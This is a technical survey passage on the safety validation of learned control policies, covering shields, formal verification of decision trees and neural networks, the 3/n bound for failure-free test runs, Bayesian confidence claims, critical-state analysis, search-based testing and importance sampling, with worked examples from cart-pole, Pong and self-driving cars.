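Another check on single decisions compares a new model with one that people already trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation as

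max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where f is the new model, f₀ is the trusted one, D measures how far apart their outputs are, and C is the set of inputs the model might conceivably receive. C should include very unlikely inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

Readable models make this easy to calculate. If both models are trees, each model's output is constant wherever two leaves overlap, so the computer only has to compare overlapping pairs. Trees with 100 and 50 leaves need at most 5,000 comparisons. The calculation is also simple for a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, because the computer can look for the extremes of each contribution separately. For large collections of trees, the computer may be able to find only upper and lower bounds.

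The maximum deviation is a stricter measure than fidelity because it covers every input in C, however rare, and measures how large a disagreement is. But Wei and colleagues stress that a large deviation is not necessarily dangerous. In one of their examples, a new mortgage model differed sharply from the trusted one for some applicants, and they suggest that an expert might prefer the new model because the old one was too crude for those applicants. They treat such a deviation as a reason to investigate.

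They studied predictions rather than control, and a small deviation is not necessarily safe in a closed loop either. For example, the robot that corrects by 1.5 times its measured distance from a line might get a new policy whose correction is always within 0.1 metres of the old one's. If measurements arrive on time, the old policy halves any error at each step, so the new policy eventually keeps the robot within 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 metres of the line. If they arrive one step late, the old policy is itself unstable, and staying close to it does not guarantee safety. Showing that a deviation is safe therefore again requires a model of the machine.

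### Putting a checked shield around an unread policy

A shield is a separate component that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. At each step it lists the actions it permits, and the policy has to choose one of them. The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety claim depends on the shield.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute shields from a model with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them. The risk of taking action a in state s, with h steps to go, is

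risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h−1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and risk(s′, h−1) is the lowest probability of breaking the requirement that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits only the least risky.

In one example, a car at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. If it keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and even full braking from there will not prevent a collision. The shield therefore permits only braking at position 3.

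With a threshold of zero, the shield rules out every action that could lead to a violation in the model. Rieder and colleagues used this setting for highway driving and for an aircraft taxiing along a centreline. A higher threshold gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the risk of one decision and assumes that the agent takes only the safest actions afterwards. In a grid world with slippery ice, they set the threshold at 7.5 percent, but an agent that keeps taking permitted risks could have a much higher chance of falling into a hole over a whole run.

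Shields can be as hard to read as the policies they restrict. The shield for a three-lane highway with variable speed is a lookup table with 232,216 entries. Rieder and colleagues convert it into two levels of decision trees. The top-level tree, with 57 nodes, sorts states by how dangerous they are. For each dangerous type of state, a smaller tree, with 45 nodes on average, shows which actions the shield permits. Users can also ask to see the likely runs that would follow a blocked action.

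This helps someone who wants to know why the shield blocked a particular action. But a reviewer of the entire shield would need to read all the smaller trees, while a single tree for the same shield has only 555 nodes. Rieder and colleagues measure how explainable a shield is by its number of nodes, and leave a user study for future work.

König and colleagues point out that a shield must be verified instead of the policy and must stay in place for as long as the system runs. The machine's sensors must also identify the current state correctly, or the shield will look up the wrong entry.

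### Readable and verifiable are different properties

Each controller in this table has some kind of proof, and they range from a rule anyone can read to a table nobody would read in full.

| Controller | Size | What the check established |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole tree of Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps in a linear model |
| Atari Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | At five tested states, small changes in the input do not change the action |
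| Tucson heating tree of An and colleagues, after editing | 3,291 nodes | The target temperature is always in the right direction |
| Highway shield of Rieder and colleagues | 232,216 entries | The car keeps a safe distance in the model |

A policy is readable if a person has the time and memory to follow it, while verifying it requires a precise model of the machine and few enough cases for a computer to check. Small trees tend to be both readable and verifiable, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse. But a tree with three comparisons can't be verified if nobody can write down how the machine moves, and a large tree may be easy to verify if the property being checked concerns single decisions.

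Computers can also verify neural networks that people do not understand. The usual kind of network is made of linear pieces, like the trees, but it is harder to check because it has many more pieces and their borders run at all angles. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared the two by computing how far the input could change without changing the action, for each of five states in Atari Pong. Checking the tree took under three seconds per state. Checking a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

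Kohler and colleagues tested small neural networks in 2025 and found that the time needed to check them grew exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to work through by hand. Each query concerned a single decision. For example, one could check whether the policy would ever push a moon lander towards the ground when it is already close. They used 500 random queries for each task because nobody has a general method for choosing queries that cover every risk.

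Proofs about whole runs of a neural network also exist, but the examples König and colleagues (2026) discuss are mostly benchmark problems like their own. For mountain car, they report that earlier proofs, for trees and for neural networks, covered only 15 to 30 percent of the permitted starting positions. They also describe Trainify, a 2022 system that divides the state space into cells and trains a network to act on whole cells instead of exact states. The verifier then considers one action per cell, much as it considers one per leaf in a tree.

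*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* converts a network into a tree that has exactly the same outputs by construction, so a proof about the tree is also a proof about the network. The paper evaluates this conversion by its effect on verification, which does not require anyone to read the tree.

A computer can prove a policy safe even if people can't read it, and readability doesn't guarantee that a proof is possible. A failed proof is more useful when the policy is a small decision tree, because people can see which rule to change.

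### What every proof assumes

A valid proof can still be wrong about the real machine, as the robot with the late measurement showed. For the robot with the one-comparison tree, the furthest position after two steps was 0.4 metres, which left a margin of 0.1 metres. Suppose the floor slopes slightly and adds up to 0.06 metres to each movement. The robot can then reach 0.52 metres after two steps, so the claim is false even though the proof contains no error. The verifier can allow for the slope by widening every box by 0.06 metres at each step, but someone first has to measure the real robot to get that figure.

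The proof also applies only to the set of starting states it assumes. For cart-pole, the pole starts within 3 degrees of upright and almost at rest. In the mountain-car proofs, the car starts with exactly zero velocity. If someone bumps the cart, or the car rolls before the policy takes over, the system may be in a state that the proof does not cover.

A proof's horizon often covers less time than its number of steps suggests. A cart-pole step usually represents 0.02 seconds, so the ten-step proof covers a fifth of a second, and VESPA's average of 92.7 steps covers less than two seconds. Proofs without a time limit need something that repeats, such as the ball's regular return to the top of the Pong screen, or a function that always decreases.

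Finally, someone has to write the requirement, and the capture-the-flag experiment showed that people often fail to notice when a rule is missing. The cart-pole requirement of Bastani and colleagues left out the cart's position, so a policy could satisfy it while driving the cart off the end of its track. The heating rule would accept a system that overshoots the comfort range in one direction and then the other all day, because each target is on the correct side of the current temperature. Finding such gaps is part of validation, and a verifier cannot do it.

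## How much can failure-free test runs show?

Testing avoids some of the assumptions behind a proof. A tester who runs the real machine needs no equations for its motion, and a delay or a sloping floor affects the test just as it would affect normal use. Testing also works even if nobody can interpret the policy. But a finite number of failure-free runs can't rule out failure and can only put an upper bound on the likely failure rate.

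### The 3/n bound

Suppose that every run fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the result of one run has no influence on the next. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5 percent, because a policy that failed any more often would have been even less likely to produce a clean record. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

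n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the policy fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of runs. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues won all 50 of its test games, which supports only a failure rate below about 6 percent at 95 percent confidence. The solver then found a start from which the tree loses, which is consistent with that bound.

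Here n is the number of runs, not decisions. A thousand cart-pole runs of 500 steps each contain half a million decisions, but these are not independent tests because each state depends on the one before. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count individual decisions by a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car, but they concede that treating these decisions as independent is an approximation at best.

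The bound also fails if the same runs were used to choose the policy. Suppose a team trains 100 policies that each fail in 0.3 percent of runs, and tests each one 1,000 times. About five of them will have no failures, by luck. If the team picks one of those five, it needs to test that policy on new runs before quoting the 3/n bound.

### A failure once in eight million runs

König and colleagues found 12 failures among 100 million random starts of the cart-pole tree, or about one in 8.3 million runs. At that rate, a tester has about a 0.012 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 runs. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs about 25 million runs, which is 3 divided by the failure rate. The 12 observed failures are compatible with a true rate between about 6 and 21 in 100 million.

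Whether such a rare failure matters depends on how often the policy runs and how much harm a failure does. If a laboratory starts the cart once a day, it can expect one failure in about 23,000 years. If a manufacturer sells the controller in a product that its customers run a million times a day in total, it can expect one about every eight days. That rate may be acceptable if a failure means a dropped pole, but not if it means a car hits someone.

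Even if every failing run scored zero instead of 500, the failures would lower this tree's average reward by only 0.00006 points. An average can also rise as a policy becomes more dangerous. For example, a delivery robot might switch to a faster route that gains it one point on every trip, but once in 10,000 trips it has a collision and loses 1,000 points. The faster route raises the average by 0.9 points, so training will favour it. A much larger penalty for collisions would make training favour the slower route, but only if collisions occur often enough during training for the penalty to have an effect.

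Running a cart-pole 25 million times is feasible in simulation, and König and colleagues simulated four times as many runs. On a physical cart, 25 million runs of 200 steps would take more than three years of nonstop testing at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. Simulation saves much of that time, but its results again depend on a model of the system.

### When conditions in use differ from the test

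The 3/n bound applies to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. Suppose a warehouse robot passes 1,000 test runs, 1 percent of them on wet floors, as in the warehouse. The bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent. If the robot then moves to a fish market where the floor is wet half the time, wet floors are 50 times as frequent as in the test, and the bound rises to 50 × 0.3 = 15 percent.

The same reasoning works for any change in conditions. If no condition is more than r times as frequent in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most r times that in the test, because each condition's contribution grows at most r-fold. The policy may do much better than this worst case. But if use includes a condition that was absent from the test, such as ice, there is no finite r, and the failure-free runs put no limit on the failure rate.

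Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, make the same point about software in general. Test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and nobody knows how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. Engineers can often test a bridge or a beam under a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that it will survive lighter ones. Software has no comparable scale from light to heavy loads, because it fails on particular combinations of events that may look ordinary.

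A learned policy with sharp thresholds has the same problem. A tree that balances a cart-pole from a starting lean of 0.05 may still fail from 0.03. All the starts from which König and colleagues' tree failed were within the ordinary starting range.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Testing falls far short of showing that a system meets the strictest requirements, such as those in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems in civil airliners. They point out that even at this rate, a single system would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

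In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

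Faster testing helps only some systems. If a controller makes one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in 0.1 seconds, Butler and Finelli's estimate for the same target falls to 1.3 years. For a flight controller that makes ten decisions a second, the estimate remains above a million years unless a test can run faster than the flight.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. If a system has run for some time without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. An observer would therefore need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

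Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rarer ones, so every further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so gaining confidence in the repair requires another long period without failure.

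Engineers have also hoped to combine several imperfect programs by majority vote, but the programs can fail on the same inputs. If three programs each failed independently once in a million inputs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion, and testers could check each program separately with a feasible number of runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Learned policies can share faults too. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong, the performance of every agent they tested collapsed, so a vote among those agents would not have helped.

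Testing can support more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear power guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to reduce the total risk further.

### How many miles for a self-driving car?

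In the best-known calculation of this kind, Kalra and Paddock worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety (*Driving to Safety*, RAND Corporation, 2016). American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover it, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

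| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

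The last row also requires an 80 percent chance that the test will detect the difference. Without that requirement, Kalra and Paddock arrive at 5 billion miles for deaths, but a test of that length has only a 50 percent chance of detecting a real 20 percent improvement in safety.

Even 275 million miles may also not be enough. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5 percent chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would still have about a one in four chance of at least one death. After a single death, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

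*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and others like it rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the formula for failure-free runs. The 5-billion-mile estimate does use the bell curve, but a fleet would average about 43 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation usable above 30.

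Actual fleets had driven far fewer miles when these studies appeared. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had passed 20 million miles by 2020. Even with no deaths, 20 million miles would support only the claim that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. This bound is 300 divided by the number of millions of miles driven without a death, so 100 million miles would lower it to 3. Less serious events take fewer miles to assess, and 20 million is several times what the table's first row requires for injuries.

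Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, roughly the distance in the table's last row. Those miles support the claim only to the extent that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

Comparisons with human drivers have further weaknesses. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. The human average also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

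They conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before such cars go on sale, and also recommend simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and limited pilot schemes. In the same discussion, a co-author of Zhao's objects to their starting point, because nobody would build a car without taking many precautions that give some confidence in its safety before the first mile. The more realistic question is how much test-driving adds to that confidence.

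### Counting a reviewer's judgement as evidence

The 3/n bound does not account for anything a reviewer has understood from reading the policy. Bayesian statistics can include this understanding in a prior, which states how probable an assessor considers different failure rates before the test. The assessor then updates these probabilities with the results.

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough to do that accurately. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor made up. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

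In its simplest form, the assessor gives two numbers. One is a target failure rate ε, well below the rate p in the safety claim. The other is θ, the probability before testing that the policy meets the target. If all n runs succeed, the least favourable prior assumes that a policy that meets the target fails at exactly the rate ε, and that any other policy fails just more often than p, where it is hardest to catch. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

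θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the claim is that a policy fails in at most one run in 1,000, the target is one in 100,000, and a review and other checks justify a θ of 90 percent. The tester then makes 755 runs without a failure. A policy that meets the target would have a 99.2 percent chance of passing them all, and one that fails slightly more often than the claim allows would have a 47 percent chance. The resulting confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.992 / (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95 percent. The 3/n bound would have required about 3,000 runs, but its 95 percent is not the probability that the claim is true.

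The saving depends entirely on θ.

| Probability before testing that the policy meets the target | Clean runs needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95 percent confidence needs no tests, so an overconfident prior can easily replace evidence. The test results would not reveal that the team in the example had started too high. If it should have started at 50 percent, its 755 clean runs justify only 68 percent confidence, and if it should have started at 10 percent, they justify 19 percent.

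The gap between ε and p also matters. If an assessor is 90 percent sure that the policy meets the claim but cannot say that it does so with any margin, failure-free runs add no confidence under this method. The least favourable prior then puts the good policies at p and the bad ones just above it, and no test can distinguish them.

If one of the 755 runs had failed, the guaranteed probability that the policy meets the target would have dropped from 95 percent to 15 percent or less, because a policy that meets the target would rarely fail in so few runs.

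What testers record about failures also matters. The monitor studied by Salako and Muhammad can brake without need or miss a real danger. They show that counting both kinds of failure together can lead to overconfident claims, even when the assessor tries to use the count cautiously. Telling the two apart takes work because, once the monitor has braked, testers cannot observe what would have happened otherwise and have to reconstruct it from the recorded data.

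### What would justify the prior?

The same formula shows how many test runs a reviewer's approval can replace. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the policy meets the target and so needs 2,973 clean runs. Suppose also, as in the earlier calculation from the study by Solomon and colleagues, that reviewers approve 90 percent of good policies. If they also approve 58 percent of bad ones, an approval reduces the number of runs needed to about 2,530. If they approve 27.3 percent of bad ones, the number falls to about 1,770. For an approval to make testing unnecessary, reviewers would have to approve fewer than 5 percent of bad policies.

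Those error rates come from people who compared policies on a grid, so they only illustrate the scale. The relevant error rate is how often reviewers approve policies that fail only slightly more often than the claim allows, which is harder to measure than it seems. A short test exposes policies that fail often, so they don't need a reviewer, but the rarer faults may be the hardest to see in the rules.

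Zhao and colleagues suggest a more direct source for θ, the share of similar systems that passed the same checks and turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. If all n earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90 percent, the θ in the example. But someone has to show that each of the eight met the target of one failure in 100,000 runs, which by the 3/n rule takes 300,000 clean runs per controller, or 2.4 million in total.

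The new policy must also resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. They discuss almost exactly the argument that supporters of readable policies would make, that a design can be simple enough to trust on logical grounds alone. They think this claim, like any other claim about a method, needs support from convincing statistics on many small, similar programs.

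None of the studies of readable policies discussed so far provides such statistics. They report scores, sizes, ratings and sometimes proofs, but not how many policies passed a review and how many of those later failed in use. For their prior, Zhao and colleagues point to simulations and to verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, rather than to readability. A small tree might make a good subsystem of this kind, but confidence in it would come from the verification and from the record of similar subsystems.

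Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive studies have often been wrong when they concluded that accidents were improbable enough to authorise operation. A prior based on a review should allow for such errors, which means more testing. In the table, lowering θ from 90 to 80 percent roughly doubles the number of clean runs required.

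## How are rare critical states found and tested?

The 3/n bound requires test runs drawn the same way as real ones, and nearly all such runs are uneventful. To find failures, testers can instead start runs in states where a wrong action would do the most damage. This often uncovers failures much sooner, but the share of failed runs no longer shows how often the policy would fail in use.

### Measuring how much an action matters

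A critical state is one in which the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to brake at once, but when no other vehicles are nearby, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up or slows down a little.

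Action values turn this idea into a number. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a)

exceeds a chosen threshold. VIPER, the procedure of Bastani and colleagues for fitting trees to networks, weights states by the gap between the best and the worst action instead.

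| Action values in the state | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.8, 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10, −100, −100 | 73.3 | 110 |
| 10 for 199 actions, −100 for one | 0.55 | 110 |

The two measures agree that the first state is harmless and the second critical. In the third, a car could have 200 possible steering angles, one of which causes a crash. That one angle barely changes the average, so the state looks almost as harmless as the first. Best minus worst would flag the state, but it would also flag nearly every other moment of driving, because a car can almost always steer off the road.

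*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin et al., 2024) defines true criticality as the expected loss of reward when a policy takes random actions for a set number of steps instead of its usual ones. For a single step, this equals the value of the best action minus the average value of all the actions, if those values are accurate and the policy normally takes the best action. Over several steps, true criticality can differ from that single-step difference. For example, one random turn of the wheel on a wide road may do no harm even if ten in a row would put the car in a ditch.

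The condition about accurate values matters for safety because a policy's action values are estimates learned from experience, and they can be wrong about exactly the dangers that were missing from training. Suppose a car's training included red lights but no crossing traffic. Its estimates for braking, coasting and accelerating at a red light might be 10, 9.8 and 9.9, when the true values are 10, −100 and −100. The estimated criticality is 0.1, so a tester who ranks states by it will pass over red lights. The true criticality is 73.3, which a tester can measure by forcing each action in a realistic simulator and recording what follows. With 100 runs for each of three actions, that takes 300 runs per state, which is practical only for a sample of states.

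Huang and colleagues also give a definition that needs no action values, in which a state is critical if the policy is nearly certain which action to take. This suits policies trained to act as randomly as they can without losing much reward. A decision tree always takes the same action in a given state, so every state would be critical by this definition. To rank states for a tree, a tester needs action values from elsewhere. The tree's neural teacher may supply them, but the tester will then miss critical states that the teacher fails to recognize.

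### Showing people the critical states

Huang and colleagues proposed showing people what a policy does in its own critical states, to help them decide whether to use the policy and when to take control from it. They tested the idea in two experiments with participants recruited online.

In the first experiment, 72 people judged a policy for Pong. Some saw a few of its supposed critical states, and others only read that it wins 95 percent of the time. The researchers had invented the sets of states, with at most one error in each. People trusted the policy much less if it moved the wrong way in a critical state, but not significantly less if the set left out an important kind of state, which would mean that the policy did not treat that kind of state as critical. Participants in the capture-the-flag study had the same difficulty with missing rules. However, with about 12 people per group,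 the Pong experiment could have detected only large effects.

In the second experiment, 60 people judged two neural networks that steer a car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once in 640. A program recorded 10,000 time steps of each network's driving and kept the most critical 10 percent. It sorted these into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical state from each. Some participants saw these ten states, others watched a minute of driving, and the rest saw randomly chosen states.

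Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations, seven of them critical. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse network than from the better one. The other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

People who had seen the critical states were also less inclined than the others to take control in critical situations, whichever network was driving. This is worrying for a safety review because both networks crashed often, although some of those crashes were unavoidable because the car could only steer and not brake. The experiment supports using critical states to compare two policies, but it gives little reason to think they would help people recognise that both are unsafe. The display also came from each network's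 own action values, so it could not include a danger that the network had never learned.

### Searching for failures

Computers can look through far more states than people can. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, describe search-based testing as the use of optimisation to generate tests that are likely to reveal faults. In their example, a policy has to land a spaceship, and the search varies the starting height and the fuel until the policy crashes. Fuzzing is a common form of this, in which a program keeps making changes to earlier tests:

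1. It runs the policy from a number of random starting states and records the reward for each run.
2. It picks one of these starts, favouring low rewards or unfamiliar behaviour.
3. It changes the start slightly and runs the policy again.
4. It keeps the new start if the result looks more promising, and returns to the second step.

If the system involves chance, the search can also choose the chance events. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, tested policies on tasks such as driving a truck along a line when braking sometimes fails. At each step, their program gives priority to the possible outcomes of the policy's action that are closest to an unsafe state. In 1,000 attempts per task, this found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random. In two block-stacking tasks, neither approach found any.

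A search for any failure may find one that requires an extremely unlikely series of events. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. A second learning program controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft. It earns a bonus for causing a failure and loses points for each disturbance, with more points lost for less probable ones.

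Suppose a drone leaves its lane if four gusts of wind add up to 6, where each gust follows a standard normal distribution. A set of gusts scores minus half the sum of their squares. One gust of 6 and three of zero score −18, while four gusts of 1.5 score −4.5, which makes the second set about 730,000 (e^13.5) times as likely. The search will therefore select the four moderate gusts, which a tester who tried only extreme weather would miss.

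A search for failures has little data to guide it if none are known at the start. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) solved this by collecting failures from weaker versions of the policy, saved earlier in training. They trained a network on those failures to predict which situations lead to failure, and used its predictions to choose tests for the final version. In *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) object that past failures do not cover everything that can go wrong, so a search based on them tends to miss new kinds. Their method divides the possible scenarios into cells. It makes small changes to promising scenarios for as long as this produces failures, and otherwise jumps to promising cells that it has rarely tested. They report an average of 56 percent more failures than earlier methods across five policies.

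Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, find dangerous states without using the policy being tested. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, a program searches for a way to the end of a level using only the actions "right" and "jump". When Mario loses a life, the program goes back and tries another action. The points where it turned back are critical, because one continuation ended in death and another did not. Testers then start the trained policy from those points. Since the search uses no learned action values, gaps in what the policy has learned don't cause it to miss dangers, but it mostly finds dangers near its own path.

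### Failures found for the same effort

Many searches use reward as a guide, which can fail when a policy is already good. In cart-pole, every run that lasts 500 steps scores 500, whether the pole hardly moved or nearly fell. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) therefore uses the tester's knowledge of the task. For each variable in the starting state, the tester names the values that make the task hardest. In cart-pole, these are the extremes of position, lean and speed. In mountain car, the hardest start is near the bottom of the valley with no speed.

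The program then spreads its tests as evenly as it can, giving priority to the hard values. Suppose it has already tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It next tests a value at or near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and then one near 0.5, which is 0.2 from its neighbours.

Lin and colleagues tried this on four neural networks that had failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests up to the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzzing methods, and QD is a search that aims for varied failures.

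| Method | Cart-pole | Moon landing | Mountain car | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-based testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Random testing needed 2.4 to 7.8 times as many tests as failure-based testing. The gain for the walking robot is probably smaller than it looks. Its network failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, or about one in 890, so the table's figure of 1,261 tests to the first failure is high partly by chance.

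On cart-pole, the three searches that use reward took three to five times as many tests as random testing, because all successful runs had the same reward. On the moon-landing task, many safe runs also had low rewards, which misdirected the searches. On mountain car, low-reward runs surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 random runs it uses to prepare, which are nearly as many as random testing needed in total.

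QD also risks missing failures because it keeps making small changes to those it has already found. On cart-pole, it found many failures but missed another group at the left end of the range.

These networks failed far more often than König and colleagues' cart-pole tree, which failed 12 times in 100 million runs, so the table does not show how any of the methods would perform on a policy that fails so rarely. Lin and colleagues also let the cart start up to 0.9 units from the centre, where the usual limit is 0.05. Some of the failures they found may therefore begin in states that an ordinary safety claim would not cover.

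### From a search to a failure rate

A search can show that a policy fails but not how often, because it deliberately picks unusual conditions. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws conditions from a distribution in which failures are common and multiplies each result by a weight,

w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in the test).

If the test makes a condition 1,000 times as frequent as it is in use, each failure under that condition counts for a thousandth.

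Suppose a robot falls whenever a sideways push exceeds 5, and pushes follow a standard normal distribution. The probability p of a fall is 2.9 in 10 million. Estimating p from n ordinary runs gives a relative error of about 1/√(np), so reducing the error to 10 percent takes 100/p runs, or about 350 million.

If the tester instead draws the pushes from a normal distribution centred on 5, about half of the runs end in a fall. Each fall is weighted by e to the power of 12.5 − 5x, where x is the size of the push, so a fall at 5.1 counts as 2.3 in a million and a fall at 5.8 as 0.07 in a million. Runs without a fall count as zero. The average over all runs estimates the failure rate, and about 570 runs give the same 10 percent error.

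This works only if the tester has found all the important ways the robot can fail. If pushes below −5 also knock the robot over, the true risk is 5.7 in 10 million. In a test centred on 5, a push below −5 has a probability of about 1 in 10²³, so it will almost certainly not occur. The tester will report 2.9 in 10 million, half the true risk, with an error bar of 10 percent, and will see no sign of the error in the data.

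Drawing half of the pushes around 5 and half around −5 would solve the problem, again with about 570 runs. But a tester will do this only after learning of the second danger, for example from a hazard analysis. Ordinary testing could rule out a danger of this size even if no one suspected it, but would take about 10 million runs by the 3/n rule.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to driving. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test at moments when doing so could cause a crash. Such moments are rare in driving data, so they cut the uneventful stretches out of the training records and joined up the rest. They then tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that the method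 evaluates a car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than normal driving, without biasing the result.

"Without bias" here means that the estimate agrees on average with the model of normal traffic built from recorded driving. If the model omits something real drivers do, the weights cannot correct for it. Checking the estimate independently on real roads would require driving distances like those Kalra and Paddock calculated.

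### Could any policy have passed?

When a search finds a crash, testers need to know whether the policy could have avoided it. The rule that decides whether a run passes or fails is called a test oracle. A simple oracle only checks whether the run reached an unsafe state. Jain and colleagues go further, with three definitions:

- A state is safe if some policy can avoid the unsafe states from there on, whatever chance events occur.
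- A bug is a safe state from which the tested policy can still end up in an unsafe one.
- A fault is a single decision, made in a safe state, that can lead to a state that is no longer safe.

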